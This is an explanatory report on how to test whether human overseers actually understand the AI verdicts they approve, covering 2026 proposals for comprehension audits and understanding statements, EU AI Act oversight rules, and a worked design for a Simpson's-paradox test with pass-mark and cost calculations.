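Suppose the dam system does not take earthquake risk into account. It reviews 100 dams and gets 90 right, but wrongly approves the other ten, which stand on dangerous faults. One official has learned perfectly how the system behaves but knows nothing about dams. Another is a dam expert who assumes the system's verdicts will match an expert's. Both must predict its verdicts and then decide which to accept.

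| | Verdicts predicted correctly | Wrong verdicts noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the system, not dams | 100 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| Knows dams, trusts the system to get them right | 90 of 100 | 10 of 10 |

The official with the perfect simulatability score would approve all ten dangerous dams. The other official would lose ten points for expecting the system to be right, but would be a much better overseer. Hong and Roth's instructions also give credit for predicting a system's mistakes. If the robot has said that Aristotle used a laptop, a participant can correctly predict that it will say the same of Plato and get a point.

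Knowing how a system behaves is still useful to an overseer. An official who has noticed that its reports on dams never mention earthquakes can check a map of faults before reading further. But the official must also know that earthquakes matter to dams, and a simulatability test doesn't check that knowledge.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that researchers should judge explanations by whether they improve decisions, and treat the ability to predict a model's output as only a stand-in for that. They prove that an explanation computed from a patient's data and the model's prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it contains nothing new. It can help a real doctor, who may overlook something in the data. But they cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with an AI's help, about half of which gave people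 explanations, and on average the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

That average covers many kinds of explanation and task, so some explanations may well help. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, whether it seems sensible to readers, and whether it helps them with their task. An explanation can seem sensible and still misrepresent the model. Sun's thesis includes a study in which people used evidence and explanations to check an AI's verdicts on factual claims, which is much closer to the official's job than predicting what the AI would say next.

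Someone can also reject a wrong verdict without understanding it, perhaps because they distrust the system in general. A test for the official would therefore need some reports with right verdicts and some with wrong ones, and the official would have to identify what in the report showed that a verdict was wrong.

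## What tests of overseers' understanding have been proposed, and is understanding needed?

In 2026, three groups of researchers proposed ways to test whether people understand the AI work they approve. None of the groups has yet tried its tests on anyone, so only the designs can be compared.

### A minimum level of understanding

In *Position* (February 2026), Lin, Ge and colleagues argue that overseers have to keep a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. An overseer below it can still approve things but can't really govern them. One above it can find faults in an answer that sounds right, rebuild the reasoning without the AI's summary, and recognise when a case should go to someone else. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another. But overseers don't need to be able to do the whole job by hand. A software developer,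 for example, may forget a programming language's syntax but must know how the program could fail.

Lin and colleagues want organisations to check these abilities from time to time with the AI switched off. Doctors could review patient charts containing planted errors, programmers could diagnose planted bugs, and students could solve novel problems without help. Only the student check explicitly calls for new cases. A chart with a planted error is also new to the doctor, but it may closely resemble the charts the doctor sees every day, so finding the error would show near transfer at most.

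Lin and colleagues leave each field to decide how much understanding is enough. They expect oversight to collapse once understanding falls below that threshold, but they have no measurements to show this. If oversight worsens gradually instead, setting a pass mark means deciding how much risk to accept. When a job makes it impossible to reach the threshold, they want the employer to redesign the work, narrow the overseer's role or give the responsibility to someone else, which seems fairer than blaming the person who signed off.

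### Changing a variable or planting an error

Companies that build dangerous machinery often write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Writing a good one used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that this no longer holds when an AI can write a coherent one. They proposed that whoever makes the decision should also write a Personal Understanding Statement, in which they claim to understand enough to decide and back this up with tests.

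They start from Elgin's account of understanding and ask for five abilities. They work out tests for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wants an AI agent to write the code for its products and whose robots share a workspace with people.

| Ability | One of the proposed tests |
|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, rebuild the routes by which bad code could cause harm |
| Explain | Describe the risks in one page for a production-line worker, who then has to answer questions about them |
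| Predict | Say which claims would weaken if the human reviewers had half the capacity |
| Challenge | Find the two or three errors planted in an analysis, without knowing how many there are |
| Revise | Give the smallest repair to the argument if a key measurement proves unreliable |

The prediction tests clearly use new cases. In one, an expert changes a single variable, for example by supposing that the safeguards work less well than claimed, and the decision-maker predicts the consequences. In another, the expert prepares six changes and keeps them secret until the test. To pass, the decision-maker must give at least five predictions that are correct or well reasoned. The question about sand under the dam is the same kind of test.

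A decision-maker could prepare for the explanation tests by memorising the safety case, although one test makes this harder by adding 15 minutes of questioning. Planted errors differ in how much understanding it takes to find them. A careful proofreader can find two figures that don't match, but noticing that a backup safeguard would fail whenever the main one does requires knowing how both work.

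Barrett and colleagues say that they devised these tests but did not take them, so nobody knows how hard they are or whether people who pass make better decisions. Several tests also have the decision-maker mark their own answers, which is a weakness because people readily overestimate their understanding. Drafting the statements was still useful, because it made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had worked on themselves. One member was wary of how complete the argument seemed, because a good argument can make people feel that they understand it before they do.

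Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest hiding known errors in the AI agent output that overseers review in their everyday work. Overseers who miss the errors would get a break, different duties or more training. This tests attention as well as understanding, since a tired expert may miss an error that they could explain when rested. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results in performance reviews.

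### An oral exam that can stop a release

In October, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) proposed audits of understanding at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Their paper, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, reports that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the public AI projects they examined, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by more than half since early 2024. Under their proposal, independent auditors would choose pieces of work, such as an experiment or a change in how a model learns, and question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The team could use AI to find and display its work, but not to answer the questions. No one would have to know everything, as long as someone on the team could answer questions about each important aspect.

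How much they have to know depends on the topic.

| Depth required | Topics |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team went about the work |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour |

The last row is there because nobody in the industry can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does.

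The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less important area and a deadline for closing it. One critical gap is enough for a fail. The company must then hold back every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the team closes the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases.

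To guard against rehearsed answers, the auditors prepare in secret and call the meeting at short notice. If an answer sounds rehearsed, they leave their agenda and ask follow-up questions, and they don't count rehearsed answers as understanding. Team members must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit is about what they understood at the time. This is stricter than an ordinary exam. Someone who studies all night may well understand the system by morning, which would reassure a council about the next decision but wouldn't show that the approval they gave last month was based on understanding.

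Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of a program that tries out different versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on. The team leader describes the design fluently. When the auditor asks what happens to a trial that stops early, the leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. The program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed trials, so a trial that broke down can beat trials that finished. The team fails the audit, although its other answers were good and colleagues had reviewed every change to the code.

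The interrupted trial was a new case for the leader, but the audit rules don't require new cases. The required questions are mainly about what the team built, why, and how it can fail. Someone who had read the right lines of code could have answered the auditor from memory. To test transfer, the auditor could have asked what would go wrong if another team used the program with different scores. The auditor decides whether to include such a question.

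A pass doesn't mean the work is right, either. In a second invented audit, an engineer dismisses an odd result for a poor reason but passes because they know what they did and can discuss it.

### How many audits are enough?

Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed to catch at least one failure. Their figures follow from a short calculation. Suppose that a share f of all the work would fail an audit. One randomly chosen piece of work then passes with probability 1 − f, and n pieces all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance p of finding at least one failure is therefore

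p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

If a quarter of the work would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding a failure, they need ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 = 16.008 audits, which rounds up to 17. They need 44 if a tenth of the work would fail, and 90 if a twentieth would.

As Bodkin and colleagues say, this assumes that the auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. Suppose a company has four teams of equal size, one of which understands none of its work while the other three understand all of theirs. If the auditors draw 17 pieces of work from the whole company, they have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If they pick one team at random and do all 17 audits there, the chance is 25%.

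The formula also assumes that the audit makes no mistakes. If half of the teams that should fail persuade the auditors to pass them, a true failure rate of 25% appears to be 12.5%, and the auditors need 35 audits instead of 17. Conversely, if auditors wrongly fail 5% of the teams that do understand their work, a company where every team understands its work still has a 58% chance of at least one fail in 17 audits, and each fail would hold up a release.

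Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150. It would show whether two auditors grading separately give the same marks. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, nobody could tell whether there were none or the audits were bad at finding them. Auditing a few people who had only read the documentation would help settle this, because a good audit should fail most of them.

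### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to enable overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must also be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its output, and override it.

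Most of this concerns how the system behaves, which an official can learn without knowing much about dams. The duty to interpret the output comes closer to requiring that the official understand a verdict. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify well how much understanding it requires. *EU AI Act Human Oversight* adds that Article 26(2) makes the organisations that use a system responsible for their overseers' competence and training. Neither Article prescribes a test.

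Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay it. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and law enforcement. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

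### The case against requiring understanding

People rely every day on experts they don't understand, and they are usually right to. Patients can't judge a surgeon's plan, and passengers fly without understanding the aircraft. The planning official has probably approved dams on the word of human engineers without being asked about sand. If the AI system has a better record than those engineers, it seems odd to demand more of the official now.

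A little understanding can also do harm. Suppose the system approves 100 dams, of which 95 are safe. An official who knows something about dams rejects three of the five unsafe ones, but also ten of the safe ones. The number of right decisions falls from 95 to 88. For dams this may be worthwhile, since a collapse is far worse than a delay. But where the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, the official would do better to accept all of the system's approvals.

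Many answers are also easier to check than to understand. Finding the factors of 30,031 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 59 by 509 to confirm them. Lean can check a proof that nobody has followed. A council could have engineers fill the new reservoir slowly while instruments measure how much water seeps under the dam, which might protect the town better than a well-informed official would.

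The official's judgement might at least add something to the system's. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave questions on general and specialist knowledge, long texts and spotting deception to more than 420 people recruited online and to the AI model GPT-5-mini. The majority answer among the people was right 49.9% of the time, and the model was right 68.9% of the time. Using the people's answer when the model was unsure raised the model's score by 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%.

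People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have reached an accuracy of at most about 78%. The model's confidence did little to identify that 8.9%, because it was often just as high when the model was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%, mainly because they adopted its correct answers. When the model was wrong, their accuracy did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues in which people and AI together checked facts better than either did alone, though simply showing people the AI's answer often didn't help.

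These results weaken the hope that a person in the loop will catch an AI's mistakes. They are weaker evidence on whether understanding helps, because the participants were not specialists and nobody had taught them the subjects or checked what they understood. Trained overseers would probably have corrected more mistakes, but GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest model, and a stronger one would have left them fewer to correct.

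### What a track record covers

A good record is evidence about cases like the ones in it. The formula for audits gives the length of record needed, with f now standing for the system's error rate. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 verdicts to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake. So 299 right verdicts in a row would be good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, provided that the next dam is like the others. If all 299 dams stood on clay, the record is weak evidence about a dam on sand. A council is also unlikely to have 299 checked verdicts, since a badly designed dam can stand for decades before it fails.

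Human experts face unfamiliar cases too, but other people can check their work. A second engineer can read the first one's report and object to it. Experts have often passed tests, too. Bodkin and colleagues cite nuclear plant operators, whose knowledge regulators certify. Patients can trust a surgeon without understanding surgery partly because other surgeons understand it. But it's possible that nobody understands an AI system's verdict in a new field.

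Lin and colleagues add that a better system can leave its overseers worse prepared. When it makes fewer mistakes, they get less practice at catching them and may be helpless against a rare and serious one. This is a good reason to keep testing overseers, but it doesn't show that those who pass would catch the rare mistake. The case for requiring understanding is strongest when a dam is unlike the earlier ones and there is no easy way to check the verdict. The system's record may well be enough when it has already judged hundreds of small dams on clay and the next one is similar.

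### Justified deference

Barrett and colleagues take a middle position, in which decision-makers may rely on other people for parts of an argument but must say which parts and why. For each part, they claim either "direct grasp", meaning they can reconstruct and defend it themselves, or "warranted deference". Warranted deference also takes some understanding, because the decision-maker must know what the part does in the argument and have good grounds for trusting whoever produced it.

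They also keep a list of what they don't understand, noting for each item whether the decision depends on understanding it. The official's list might look like this.

| Part of the report | Does the official understand it? | Does the decision depend on understanding it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the software calculates seepage | Only what it is for | No, only the result matters | Record the gap and carry on |
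| Why the soil samples show clay | Partly | Yes | Rely on the geologist, and say why |
| Whether the dam would survive an earthquake | No | Yes | Find out, or don't approve |

Deferring to others seems more realistic than asking one person to understand everything, but Barrett and colleagues don't say what would justify a whole chain of deference. For example, a chief executive may defer to the head of technology, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Deference also requires someone worth deferring to. One of RobotCorp's safeguards was so new that no established practice existed for it, and Barrett and colleagues concluded that deference could not fill that gap. If an AI system wrote the part in question, there may be no person who understands it, and trust would then have to rest on checks or on the system's record on similar cases.

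A tester can also use new cases to examine deference. In one of Barrett and colleagues' tests, the decision-maker learns that the technical team they relied on did not properly understand a risk either, and has to say how this affects the decision. For example, the council could tell the official that the geologist had drilled on only one side of the valley. An official who knew why they trusted the geologist should see that this trust doesn't extend to the other side, even if they couldn't tell clay from silt.

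## How could a new-case test be built for one AI verdict?

Suppose a health official must award a contract for heart operations to one of two hospitals. An AI system reports that hospital B is safer than hospital A, although B's overall death rate is more than three times as high.

| | Low-risk patients who died | High-risk patients who died | All patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 9 of 900 (1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |
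| Hospital B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |

B has more deaths because most of its patients are high-risk, but its death rate is lower in both groups. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. The system's explanation is that a fair comparison has to adjust for patient mix. If each hospital treated 1,000 patients from each group at the rates in the table, 110 would die at A and 85 at B.

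The official could learn to repeat "adjust for patient mix" in a few seconds, so the test described here is meant to show whether they understand the phrase. Its design combines methods from research on concept inventories, transfer and proof comprehension with the practice of licensing exams. Nobody has built the test or tried it on an overseer.

The closest practice in regular use is the short test that some clinics and medical trials give people before they consent. Sastry, Pisal and colleagues (2004), in *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India*, describe one from an antenatal clinic in Pune. Women had to answer at least six of eight questions adequately before they could sign the consent form for an HIV test. The share who met this standard was 38% after the usual group session, 72% with posters and 96% after individual counselling. This shows that a test can be short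 enough to give before a single decision. But the questions covered points such as whether a woman could refuse the test and what her signature meant, so she could pass just by remembering the session.

### What the verdict rests on

Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, advise anyone who makes a professional licensing exam to start by clearly stating its purpose, because the purpose determines what belongs in the exam. For this test, the statement might be that an official who passes can tell when figures like these show that B is safer and when they don't. A pass wouldn't show whether the official understands heart surgery or can predict the system's next report.

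The tester then lists the ideas that the verdict needs:

- A hospital's overall death rate depends on its mix of patients as well as on its death rate in each group, and these two hospitals have different mixes.
- B's death rate really is lower in both groups.
- The patients' risk reflects how ill they were before the hospital treated them.

The system's explanation mentions only the patient mix. Writing the list can therefore show that an explanation is incomplete before anyone takes a test on it. If the report doesn't say when the staff assessed each patient's risk, the official should ask.

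The list may also expose a weakness in the verdict. B had one death among its low-risk patients, and two more would have raised its rate in that group to 1.5%, above A's. A careful official might well answer that there are too few deaths to tell. To avoid failing people for a good objection, the tester should state in each question that the rates have been stable for years. The tester should also pass the objection on to whoever is relying on the verdict.

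### Finding out how readers go wrong

Next, a few people who know about as much as the official read the report, explain the verdict in their own words and say what would change it. The makers of concept inventories do this with far more people. *Developing an Action Concept Inventory (2016)* describes 31 interviews to collect students' reasoning about a physics topic and 20 more to check the finished questions. Fagan (2019), in *Assessing ITP Students' Validating Ability*, surveyed 228 mathematicians about common faults in proofs and tried a multiple-choice test on 187 students.

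A test for one contract can't use that many people, but six readers would probably reveal the common mistakes. If 30% of readers make a particular mistake, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) that at least one of the six makes it. For a mistake that 10% make, the chance is only 47%.

One reader might think that B has more deaths because it is bigger, although both hospitals treated 1,000 patients. Another might count the high-risk patients at each hospital without considering their share of the total. A third might conclude that figures for separate groups are always better than overall figures. For each mistake, the test can include a question that a reader who makes it will answer wrongly.

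*Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories (2014)* recommends writing the wrong answers in students' own words, then interviewing other students to check that those who choose the right answer do so for the right reason. The official's test could be checked the same way, with two or three fresh readers in place of the students.

### Four questions

Each question has two options, and the test-taker also gives a reason. Some questions change the surface and keep the structure, while others do the reverse. If a question changed both, a wrong answer wouldn't show which change caused the mistake.

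The first question replaces the hospitals with airlines. Utah State University's *Simpson's Paradox* gives real figures for flights from two airports.

| | Delayed from Los Angeles | Delayed from Phoenix | Delayed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Airlines | 11.1% | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| America West | 14.4% | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The test question is which airline gives a passenger the smaller chance of a delay from either airport. The answer is Alaska, even though a larger share of its flights were late overall. Delays were less common in Phoenix, where 87% of America West's flights started, compared with 29% of Alaska's. The airports correspond to the risk groups, so someone who has memorised "adjust for patient mix" will answer correctly if they treat the airports as a kind of patient mix.

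This question may not be new. The documentation for fastR2's *AirlineArrival* (2023), a version with five airports and 11,000 flights, traces the data to a 1994 magazine article and says that such data appear in many textbooks. An official who once took a statistics course may remember the answer. A question about two invented bus companies would be safer.

A new surface can also make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the idea. In *Examining the role of context in statistical literacy outcomes*, Phadke, Beckman and Lock Morgan (2022) rewrote 31 of the 37 questions in a statistics test to be about the Covid-19 pandemic, keeping the structure as close as they could, and randomly gave students one version or the other. The average score was 19.3 on the original and 18.4 on the new version. The share of correct answers changed by less than five percentage points on about half the rewritten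 questions, but on one it fell from 65% to 34%. The original of that question was about students' confidence that they would do well in a statistics class, and the new one was about how overwhelming people in Vietnam found the official news. The tester should therefore try each new surface on people who already understand the idea.

The second question goes back to hospitals. Hospital C treated 450 low-risk and 150 high-risk patients, and 18 of the 600 died. Hospital D treated 900 low-risk and 300 high-risk patients, and 60 of the 1,200 died. Could a difference in patient mix explain why D has the higher death rate? The answer is no, because a quarter of the patients at each hospital were high-risk. Adjusting both to that common mix leaves the death rates at 3% for C and 5% for D. A person reciting the rule will probably say yes, especially if they notice that D had twice as many high-risk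 patients. The question leaves out the death rates for each risk group because someone could use them to work through the adjustment and get the right answer without seeing why it made no difference.

The third question contains an arithmetic error. A report compares hospitals E and F and concludes that F's death rate is lower in both groups.

| | Low-risk patients who died | High-risk patients who died |
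|---|---|---|
| Hospital E | 9 of 900 (1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Hospital F | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 96 of 800 (8%) |

The figures don't support the conclusion, because 96 out of 800 is 12%. With the error corrected, F does worse than E with high-risk patients, and the pattern behind the original verdict is gone. Someone who recites the rule will see a familiar table and conclusion and say that the figures support it.

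A good proofreader could find this error without understanding the verdict, so the test also needs an error that doesn't affect the conclusion. In another version, every figure for the groups is right, but the report gives F's overall death rate as 5.6% when it should be 6.5%. The conclusion still holds because it depends on the rates within each group. A proofreader would find both errors, but would need to understand the argument to know which one mattered.

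The fourth question uses the original table for A and B, but now the patients at the two hospitals were equally ill when they arrived, and the staff assessed their risk on the third day of treatment. The safer hospital is now A, because 800 in 1,000 patients became high-risk at B, compared with 100 in 1,000 at A. Comparing patients within each risk group hides the harm B did by making so many of them high-risk. The overall rates, 1.9% at A and 6.5% at B, include that harm. The person reciting the rule still adjusts for risk and chooses B.

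*Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle (2024)* also advises relying on the overall figures when the thing being compared affects which group someone falls into. *Causal Confirmation Measures* contrasts two medical examples. Kidney stone size can affect both the choice of treatment and the result, so doctors should compare treatments among patients with stones of similar size. But if a treatment works partly by changing blood pressure, sorting patients by their blood pressure afterwards would leave part of its effect out of the comparison.

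The difference matters to real hospitals. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, adjusts hospitals' death rates for conditions that patients had on arrival, but tries not to adjust for complications of their care. Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims*, tested what would happen if Medicare used hospitals' own records of what was present on arrival, instead of a general rule about which conditions might be complications. For deaths after heart attacks, about 27% of 2,352 hospitals moved to a different fifth of the ranking. That figure excludes small rural hospitals, which don't have to keep such records. *Impact of date stamping on patient safety measurement in patients undergoing CABG* mentions earlier work that found a similar effect on hospital rankings.

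Someone could also memorise a better rule, such as "adjust only for what was recorded before treatment". But *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* points out that timing alone can't determine what to adjust for, since a later measurement may reflect an earlier cause. A further question could therefore say that staff entered each patient's risk on the third day but copied it from the examination on arrival, in which case B is safer again. For the same reason, the fourth question has to say that the patients were equally ill at the start. Otherwise, nobody could tell how much of the difference in risk came from the hospitals.

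| Question | Right answer | Answer from "adjust for patient mix" |
|---|---|---|
| Airline delays | Alaska | Alaska |
| Equal patient mixes | Mix can't explain the difference | Mix can explain it |
| Arithmetic error | The conclusion fails | The conclusion holds |
| Risk assessed after treatment | A is safer | B is safer |

Two more questions on other subjects bring the total to eight. One compares two schools' exam results, with pupils grouped by their marks before they joined. The other compares the pass rates of two driving schools whose learners were equally good at the start, with learners grouped by their results in a mock test at the end of the course. Adjusting for these groups is right in the first question but wrong in the second, because good teaching improves the mock results.

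| | The memorised rule gives the right answer | The memorised rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Harmless misprint; risk copied from the examination on arrival | Equal mixes; arithmetic error; risk assessed after treatment |
| Other subjects | Airlines; schools | Driving schools |

An official who answers correctly about the hospitals but not the other subjects may understand this verdict but have trouble seeing where else the idea applies. For this contract, that is a much smaller worry than an official who answers everything in the left-hand column correctly and everything in the right-hand column incorrectly.

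### Before and after, without the AI

To show that the system's explanation helped, the tester has to give the official one set of eight questions before the official reads the report and a matching set afterwards. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check on AI tutors. An AI model that has failed a question reads a tutoring conversation and then tries a different question that needs the same skill. In the paper's main scoring, simulated learners also get no credit for agreeing with the tutor or repeating an idea it has just supplied. When marking the official's reasons, the tester could likewise give no credit for sentences copied from the report.

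If the only aim is to decide whether the official is ready to sign, the second set is enough, and leaving out the first saves money.

The official can use the report and a calculator during the test, because they will have both when they make the decision, but they can't use the AI system. Margolis and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which doctors could use an electronic reference work during a timed exam. Access to it didn't hurt their performance or change what the exam measured. The researchers thought that without a time limit, the exam might measure skill at looking things up, and someone who wasn't a doctor might pass. A time limit doesn't stop an official from relying on an AI system, so someone has to supervise the test.

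### The pass mark

Suppose the pass mark is seven out of eight. Someone who guesses has 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One pattern has all eight right and eight have exactly one wrong, so a guesser passes 9 times in 256, or 3.5% of the time. Someone who understands the verdict may still slip. If they get each question right 90% of the time, their chance of passing is

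0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1 = 0.43 + 0.38 = 0.81

so they fail about one time in five. Changing the pass mark or the number of questions gives these results.

| Questions | Pass mark | Guesser passes | Person who is right 90% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6% | 66% |
| 8 | 6 | 14% | 96% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 81% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.4% | 43% |
| 16 | 13 | 1.1% | 93% |

The choice of questions matters far more than the pass mark for someone who always applies the memorised rule. They get all eight questions right and pass if the structure never changes, but get only four right and fail if it changes in half of them. Suppose half of the officials understand the verdict and the other half only apply the rule. If the structure never changes, everyone who only applies the rule passes, compared with 81% of those who understand. By the calculation used earlier for the dam officials, a pass would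 then lower the chance that an official understands the verdict from 50% to 45%.

Two questions with a changed structure would be enough to fail the reciter, but using four of the eight also guards against an official who always rejects the memorised answer. That official could do well if most of the questions had a changed structure. With an even split, they would score four out of eight, the same as the reciter.

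A reciter who notices something odd about the four changed questions and guesses on those would pass 31% of the time, so the test also asks for reasons. The calculations also assume that slips are independent, which isn't quite true. Someone who understands everything except the point about when the staff assessed the risk will probably get both the late assessment and driving school questions wrong, score six and fail. Failing them seems right here, because this gap could lead the official to choose the more dangerous hospital.

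Licensing bodies often set the pass mark by the Angoff method. For each question, experts estimate the chance that a barely qualified candidate would answer correctly, and then they add up the estimates. If they estimated 95% for two of the official's questions, 90% for three, and 85%, 80% and 75% for the other three, the pass mark would be seven. Experts find these estimates hard to make, partly because they forget what it was like to know less. Margolis and colleagues suggest having them first take some of the questions themselves, without the answers and under the same time limit as the candidates.

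The pass mark has to be fixed before anyone takes the test. Otherwise, a manager who needs a signature by Friday may decide that five is good enough. Margolis and colleagues also warn against moving a pass mark to get a desired pass rate, but they do want those who set it to weigh the harm to the public when an unqualified person passes against the harm to a qualified person who fails. In the official's case, failing someone who understands might only delay the contract by a week.

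Consent tests vary a good deal in strictness. *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial* describes a pass mark of eight out of ten with two attempts, and *A dose-reduction HPV vaccine immunobridging trial of two HPV vaccines* describes a pass mark of over 90% with two retakes. Volunteers in a Kenyan trial that deliberately infected them with malaria had to answer every question correctly within three attempts. *Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study* reports that all 146 people screened needed at least two attempts, and 55% needed three.

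Retakes help people who understand, but they also let more guessers through. With three attempts at the official's test, each with fresh questions, someone who is right 90% of the time would have a 99% chance of passing, and a guesser would have a 10% chance. If the questions stayed the same and someone explained the mistakes after each attempt, the third attempt would mostly test memory.

### What one decision can bear

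At three minutes each, eight questions take 24 minutes and 16 take 48. Teachers often allow about a minute for a multiple-choice question, but these questions require reading tables and writing reasons. The time limit should depend on how much speed the job requires. Margolis and colleagues describe a law graduate with a reading disability who asked for double time on West Virginia's bar exam and was offered time and a half. A member of the licensing board testified that lawyers have to be able to work under time pressure, and the court sided with the board. An official with a month to choose a hospital doesn't need to be fast, so the limit should be generous.

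Money is a bigger obstacle. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) reports that writing and reviewing one multiple-choice question for the main national school tests in the United States costs $1,000 to $2,500. Trying it out on pupils costs another $25,000 to $35,000, and about half the new questions fail at that stage. Other testing programmes spend from hundreds of dollars to just under $3,000 per question in total.

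If half the official's questions failed too, the tester would have to write 16 to get eight. At the prices other programmes pay, this would cost up to $48,000. Adding one set for before the report and another for a retake would triple the bill. That may be reasonable for a large hospital contract, but it is far too much for each of the dozens of smaller verdicts an official might approve in a month.

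An AI system can now draft questions very cheaply, but that may not save much, since trialling questions for the national school tests cost at least ten times as much as writing them. Some licensing bodies don't want AI drafts anyway. The association of psychology licensing boards in the United States and Canada (ASPPB) has psychologists write all its questions, according to its *How an Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology® (EPPP) Item is Developed*. It trials new questions in real exams without counting them towards the score, and analyses the results after about two years.

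No contract can wait that long, so the official's test would have to be used without the statistics that licensing bodies rely on, and too few people would take it to produce them later. Even in education, authors sometimes publish a test before checking it. *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn? (2026)* presents a concept inventory on designing charts and leaves the interviews and statistical checks for the next phase. For small licensing programmes, Margolis and colleagues discuss the simpler standard of having enough questions on each important idea. The official's test has at least two on each of the three ideas, which is not many but is better than one.

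Spreading the work of building a test over many verdicts would help more than building each test less carefully. Health authorities often compare hospitals, and they could reuse a question about equal patient mixes with new names and numbers. The National Academies make a similar recommendation, that experts check a model for a whole family of questions instead of each question separately. An authority that reused questions could also find out whether its test works. It could give officials who passed and officials who failed some old hospital comparisons whose right answers it knows, and see whether those who failed do worse. Licensing bodies have trouble checking their tests because people who fail never get to practise.

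For a small, one-off decision, the tester could ask only the questions about equal mixes and the late assessment of risk, and spend ten minutes discussing the answers with the official. Two questions can't support a reliable pass mark, but these two are the most likely to expose someone who is only reciting the rule. Any statistician could write them and check the answers, which wouldn't be possible in a field that only the AI system knows well.

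## Who can set and mark the test when the AI knows the field best?

Suppose the AI system proposes sealing the ground under the dam with a gel it designed. No engineer has used the gel, and the chemists who read the report can follow only parts of it. The council wants to test the official on new cases, such as whether the seal would still hold if the water were salty, but nobody on its staff can write the answer key.

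The Force Concept Inventory didn't have this problem. Physicists agree on what happens when a truck hits a car, and Halloun and Hestenes had spent three years collecting students' mistakes to use as wrong options. A new field may have neither agreed answers nor recorded mistakes.

The council could ask the AI system to write the test as well as the report. Suppose the system writes ten questions, three of them about salt water, and its answer key is wrong on those three because it has missed that salt weakens the gel. If the pass mark is eight, an official who has accepted everything in the report passes with ten, while a chemist who knows what salt does to such gels fails with seven.

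*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) describes a related problem in university mathematics. A correct answer used to be evidence of a student's competence, but now the student and an AI may have produced it together. Osano proposes that people delegate to an AI only as far as they can independently verify its work. In the council's case, the AI may have shaped both the official's answers and the key, so the key needs an independent check.

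### Can an AI model write the key?

A model that explains a concept perfectly may still get questions about it wrong. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that short tests work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. If AI models go wrong in ways that people don't, they could pass the same tests without understanding the concept.

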